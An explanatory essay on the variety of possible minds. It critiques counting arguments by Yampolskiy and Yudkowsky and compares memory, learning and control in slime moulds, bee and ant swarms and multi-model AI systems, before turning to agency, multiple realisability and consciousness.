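Yampolskiy tries to prove that there are infinitely many minds. He treats a mind as a program, a string of 0s and 1s. Suppose a mind's favourite number is N. If we copy the mind and change its favourite number to N + 1, the copy knows something different, so he counts it as a new mind. Repeating the change gives as many minds as there are whole numbers. He gets the same result by making one mind wait a nanosecond after each step, another wait two nanoseconds, and so on.

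The proof works if minds that differ by a single fact count as different minds, but then it establishes very little. A person with unlimited memory could have any favourite number, so the same argument gives infinitely many human minds and can't show that they are a small share of the total. The proof also counts a slower copy of a mind as a different mind, even if both solve the same problems in the same way.

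Yudkowsky considered only minds that can be described in a trillion bits or fewer. A trillion bits allow 2^1,000,000,000,000 different strings, so he reasoned that any claim about all minds has about that many chances to be false. But a claim can hold for every case, however many cases there are. For example, every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, though there are infinitely many whole numbers. Most of the strings also don't describe minds. Yampolskiy notes that a theorem in computer science rules out any general test for whether a program has a property such as being a mind, so nobody can count the strings that do describe one.

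Yudkowsky's practical advice is still sound, because someone who predicts what an AI will do by imagining themselves in its place is generalising from one species. However, engineers design AI systems deliberately and usually train them on human writing, so these systems may be much more like us than most possible minds are.

Yampolskiy also argues that no person could ever fully understand some minds, because those minds have more possible states than a human brain. This follows only if understanding a system requires a separate brain state for each of its states. A mileage counter with enough dials has more possible states than a brain, but a child can understand how it works.

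Studying real systems is more informative than counting possible ones. A person's memory, learning and control are mainly in one brain, but several other systems arrange them very differently.

### A cell that solves mazes

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei, and it can spread over 900 square centimetres. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, reviews what it can do without neurons. Its body is a network of tubes that contract and relax rhythmically. Food speeds up the rhythm nearby and softens the cell, so more fluid flows towards the food. Each part also influences the rhythm of its neighbours, which spreads the effect through the body. Tubes that carry more fluid thicken, and the others shrink. Experimenters let a mould fill a maze with food in two places. With no part of the cell directing the rest, it withdrew from the dead ends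 and longer routes until a single tube connected the food by the shortest path.

Some of the mould's memory is in its tubes, because a tube that thickened near food stays thicker afterwards. Some is outside its body, in the trail of slime it leaves behind. The mould usually avoids slime it finds, which stops it from searching the same ground twice. When experimenters covered the whole dish with slime beforehand, the mould became much worse at escaping from a U-shaped trap. But in complicated mazes, the trail kept moulds from backing out of a dead end.

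Slime moulds can also learn in a simple way called habituation, in which a response fades with repetition. Moulds that had to cross a bridge containing bitter quinine to reach food gradually stopped hesitating over five days. They still avoided caffeine, so they weren't just tired or less sensitive to everything. In one experiment, though, moulds avoided salt more after repeated exposure. *Mathematical modeling for a primitive form of habituation in an amoeba* (Nishi, Tero and colleagues, 2026) is one of the continuing attempts to explain habituation in slime moulds. Reid finds no convincing evidence that they can learn that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs did.

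### A decision that no bee makes

A honeybee swarm that needs a new home sends out scouts. A scout that finds a possible site returns and dances to recruit others, more vigorously if the site is good. She may also give stop signals to bees dancing for other sites, and a bee that receives several signals stops supporting her site. The swarm decides when enough scouts support the same site. *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* reports that most bees never visit any site and most of those that do visit only one, yet swarms consistently agree on the best one.

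*Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* gives a model of how this happens. With two sites, the share of scouts supporting one of them changes at this rate:

change in x = γu + ρux − αx − βxy

Here x is the share of scouts supporting this site, y is the share supporting the other, and u is the share supporting neither. The four terms represent scouts that find the site themselves, scouts recruited by others, scouts that lose interest, and scouts deterred by stop signals. Suppose that half the scouts are undecided and a quarter support each site. If γ and α are 0.1, β is 1, and ρ is 1 for the better site and 0.8 for the other, support for the better site grows by 8.75 percentage points per unit of time and support for the other by 6.25. The better site therefore takes the lead, even though no bee has compared the two.

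Each scout remembers the sites she has visited, so the swarm's memory of the sites is divided among the scouts. Individual bees learn about sites, and the swarm learns which is best as support shifts between them. Control consists of many brief contacts between neighbouring bees.

Ants choose nests in a similar way. *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups* describes ants that wait longer before recruiting others to a poor nest, so good nests gain support faster. At first the ants lead recruits to a nest slowly, one at a time. Once enough ants are recruiting for the same nest, they carry the others, which is quicker. When ants look for food, part of the colony's memory is in scent trails on the ground, which are stronger on the way to better food.

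*A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* points out that this way of choosing is less accurate than comparing all the options, which single ants and bees don't seem to do.

### Language models with partners

Engineers have also divided thinking between different programs. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A language model suggests steps in a proof, a search program selects which ones to explore, and a proof checker called Lean accepts only steps that follow logically. The system's memory consists of the model's weights and a record of the partial proofs so far. It learns by adjusting the weights when the checker confirms a proof, and it kept learning during the contest by practising on variations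 of the problems.

Combining an unreliable model with a program that checks its answers can produce a reliable system. If only one proposed proof in a thousand is correct, 10,000 independent attempts will include at least one correct proof more than 99.99 per cent of the time, and the checker will find it. This works only where a program can check an answer with little computation, which it can't do for a business plan or an apology.

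Other systems consist of several language models. In 2025 Anthropic described one that does research. A lead model makes a plan, gives parts of the question to several copies of a smaller model, and combines their reports. Each copy keeps a record of its own work, and the lead model saves its plan outside its limited working record so that the plan isn't lost. None of the weights change during the task, so anything the system learns must be stored in these records. On Anthropic's own test, the system scored 90 per cent higher than a single model. It also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, so some of the gain probably came from extra computation rather than the division of work.

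It is hard to say how many agents such a system contains. Gardner and Baulin note that some broad definitions of "agent" would include thermostats and even soap bubbles. We could count each copy as one agent or the whole group as one, and we can't tell which is right from how the programs run.

### What can vary

Many features that are fixed in people can vary in machines, and some of them also vary in slime moulds.

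| | Person | Language model | Slime mould |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Impossible | Exact | A piece cut off becomes a separate mould within minutes |
| Pausing | Impossible, since the brain works even in sleep | Can stop mid-task and continue later from a saved state | Can dry out, lie dormant and revive |
| Merging | Impossible | Sometimes works for closely related models | Two moulds can fuse |
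| Speed | Nearly fixed | Depends on the chips | Depends on temperature |
| Shared memory | Only through speech, writing and other signals | Copies can use the same files | Moulds respond to one another's trails |
| Number of bodies | One | None, one or many | One, until something divides it |

Copying is the hardest thing to reconcile with ordinary ideas about minds. Yampolskiy argues that nobody can truly clone a mind, because the copies immediately start having different experiences and soon differ as much as twins do. This argument applies to systems that keep learning, but a language model's weights stay the same during use, so a thousand copies can each have a different conversation and still have identical weights afterwards.

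During training, copying makes it unclear how much experience a learner has had. Developers often put copies of a model on many chips, give each one different text, average the adjustments that the copies calculate, and apply the result to all of them. If a thousand copies each read a million words this way, the model learns from a billion words in the time it takes to read a million. If the copies stopped sharing their adjustments, there would be a thousand learners, each with a million words of experience. A person has experiences one after another, so more experience takes more time. Anyone who compares how quickly people and machines learn therefore has to say whether they mean words or hours.

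A shared file complicates the idea of one memory. If one copy learns a customer's new address and writes it in the file, the others can look it up, although their weights have not changed. Some would say the copies remember the address, and others that they only know where to find it. The same question applies to a slime mould that uses its trail to avoid places it has already searched.

Copies are also less useful than separate thinkers for checking one another's work. If three people are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time. Three copies that always make the same mistakes are still right only 70 per cent of the time. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so copies don't always make the same mistakes, and the benefit of a vote is somewhere in between.

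In one experiment, researchers let a slime mould that had got used to a repellent fuse with one that hadn't, and the part that came from the inexperienced mould became just as likely to cross the repellent as the other part. The researchers concluded that one mould had acquired a learned behaviour from the other, but Reid objects that after fusing there was only one mould. A later study suggested that the memory was the repellent itself, in this case salt that the mould had absorbed and spread through its body, so the memory could mix when moulds fused.

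Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks usually produces a network that works poorly, because weights in the same position have different functions in each network. Averaging can work if both networks began as copies of the same trained model.

Division may preserve memory too. *On Having No Head* (Baluška and Levin, 2016) describes how researchers cut a mould in half and separated the halves, which continued to explore in similar ways.

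### Three maps of cognition

In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) try to diagram the space of minds. They count any system that senses, processes and acts on information as having some degree of cognition, and place known examples on three maps, each with three axes.

- The map of systems without neurons includes bacteria, slime moulds and xenobots, which are tiny robots made of living cells. Its axes are the complexity of a system's arrangement in space, of its computing and of its development.
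- The map of systems with neurons also includes robots and AI. Its axes are agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents.
- The map of people paired with AI has one axis for the complexity of the AI and one for how much the person and the AI exchange. According to the main text, the remaining axis is how much control the person keeps. According to the diagram's caption, it is the complexity of the person's own thinking, so it isn't clear what the positions on this axis mean.

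On every map, the known systems form clusters with large empty regions between them. Solé and colleagues explain these gaps partly by evolution, which depends on what came before and favours designs that save energy and suit an animal's way of life. Engineers also tend to build with familiar materials, and some combinations may be physically unworkable. Solé and colleagues think that much of the empty space on the first map holds designs that nobody has tried. But the maps can't show whether a particular region is empty because its designs are impossible, because evolution couldn't reach them, or because nobody has built one. Language models have since filled a region of the third map that had been almost empty, so the designs missing from that region were not impossible.

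The systems' positions on the maps are judgements about which ones have more of a quality. Solé and colleagues say the space is "not metric", meaning that distances on the maps have no definite size. So we can't say what share of a map is empty, and stretching one axis would make a gap look bigger without any change in the systems.

### Why machines score low on agency

On the second map, artificial systems cluster where computation is high and agency is low. Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to keep itself going as an organised whole by controlling how it interacts with its surroundings. They also give a formula:

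agency = |∂J/∂π|

π is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. J is the total viability it can expect over some period, where viability measures how far it is from breaking down or dying. Agency is therefore how strongly the system's choices affect its survival. Suppose a bird's average viability over a day is 0.8 if it looks for food and 0.2 if it sits still, so its choice makes a difference of 0.6. A chess program might score 0.99 whether it plays well or badly, because the computer stays on either way, so its choices make no difference.

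Solé and colleagues explain that people can copy, pause and restart an artificial system without harming it, that its goals come from outside it, and that it loses little when it fails. Gardner and Baulin make a similar distinction by reserving the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which at present probably means only living things.

So machines have low agency largely because of how agency is defined, and we learn little from this about how they think. The same program would gain agency if engineers put it in a robot that had to find its own electricity. The period over which agency is measured also matters, since a company might withdraw a chatbot that answers badly for a year. A patient on life support also has little agency by this formula but may be thinking hard.

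Agency doesn't require much computing either. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. When its readings left a safe range, it changed its own connections at random until the readings returned to that range. Few customers want a computer whose survival depends on its own choices, which may be the main reason there are no machines high in both agency and computation.

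Solé and colleagues expect hybrids of living and artificial parts to fill some of the gaps. Researchers have already put robots into groups of insects that accepted them as members, and the robots could change the group's decisions even when outnumbered.

### Do many designs mean many kinds of mind?

Different machinery can do the same thing, so a large number of designs doesn't imply an equally large number of kinds of mind. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this point to argue against the view that pain is simply a particular physical state of the brain. An octopus and a person have very different brains, yet both can plausibly feel pain. Putnam concluded that a state is pain because of its function, meaning what causes it and what it leads to. Philosophers use the term multiple realisability for the idea that different physical systems can have the same mental state. If this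 idea is right, many of the substrates on a list may support the same kind of mind.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro argued in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016) that philosophers had too easily accepted examples of multiple realization, in which different physical systems produce the same kind of mental state. In Shapiro's best-known illustration, a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same shape don't count as different realizations, because they pull out a cork in the same way. Two corkscrews count only if their mechanisms differ. By this standard, moving a neural network from one chip to another doesn't produce a new way of thinking, and neither would moving it to neurons if every step stayed the same.

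Systems that look very different may work in the same way. In a standard model of how brains decide, evidence for each option builds up in competing groups of neurons until one group reaches a threshold. Support for nest sites builds up among bees in much the same way. *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making* notes that some researchers have found strong similarities between how neurons interact in brain circuits and how animals interact in groups.

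Slime moulds share some human weaknesses. Reid describes moulds that had no preference between two options, one with more food and the other with less of the light they avoid. When experimenters added a third, worse option, the moulds began to prefer one of the original two. People's choices can shift in the same way. Like people, slime moulds also make more mistakes when they decide quickly, and they judge lengths by their ratio rather than their absolute difference. These similarities, like some of those between brains and AI systems, suggest that some problems have few good solutions.

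However, systems that solve the same problem can differ in important ways. Reid and a colleague tested slime moulds in a maze with more than 32,000 possible routes, the same maze they had used to test ants. The ants were more likely to settle quickly on the best route, but the moulds adapted better when the maze changed. The two systems are the same kind if we describe them only as finding short paths, but different kinds if we include their different strengths. The number of kinds of mind therefore depends on how much detail we include, and anyone building a theory has to choose the level of detail that matters for its purpose.

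The examples rule out some supposed requirements. A system can remember things outside its body, choose well without a central controller, and pick the best option even if no part of it has compared them all. But slime moulds and ant colonies do these things only for a narrow range of problems. The systems with the widest abilities are animals with brains and AI systems that learned largely from what people wrote. So we have good evidence that there are many ways to find food or choose a nest, but much less evidence that there are many ways to be generally intelligent.

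### Thinking and experience

A system might also think well without being conscious, meaning without there being anything it is like to be that system. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) discussed Sloman's idea and asked how consciousness is distributed through the space. Reasoning tests can't settle this, because they measure only what a system does.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that people tend to link intelligence with consciousness because the two go together in humans. He doubts that computation alone is enough for experience, because what a brain does is hard to separate from what it is made of, whereas a computer's program is separate from its hardware. He thinks the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive, and that experience may depend on that living process. If so, simulating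 a brain on a computer might produce no experience, just as simulating a storm produces no actual rain.

An argument that the philosopher David Chalmers made in the 1990s also serves as a reply. In his thought experiment, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. The person would keep behaving normally and say that nothing had changed. Chalmers found it implausible that their experience could fade away without their noticing, so he concluded that the material doesn't matter as long as the organisation stays the same. Seth doubts that such replacements are possible, because neurons are living cells that do more than pass on signals. Even if Chalmers is right, his argument applies only to a machine that reproduces the brain's organisation in fine detail, which no language model does.
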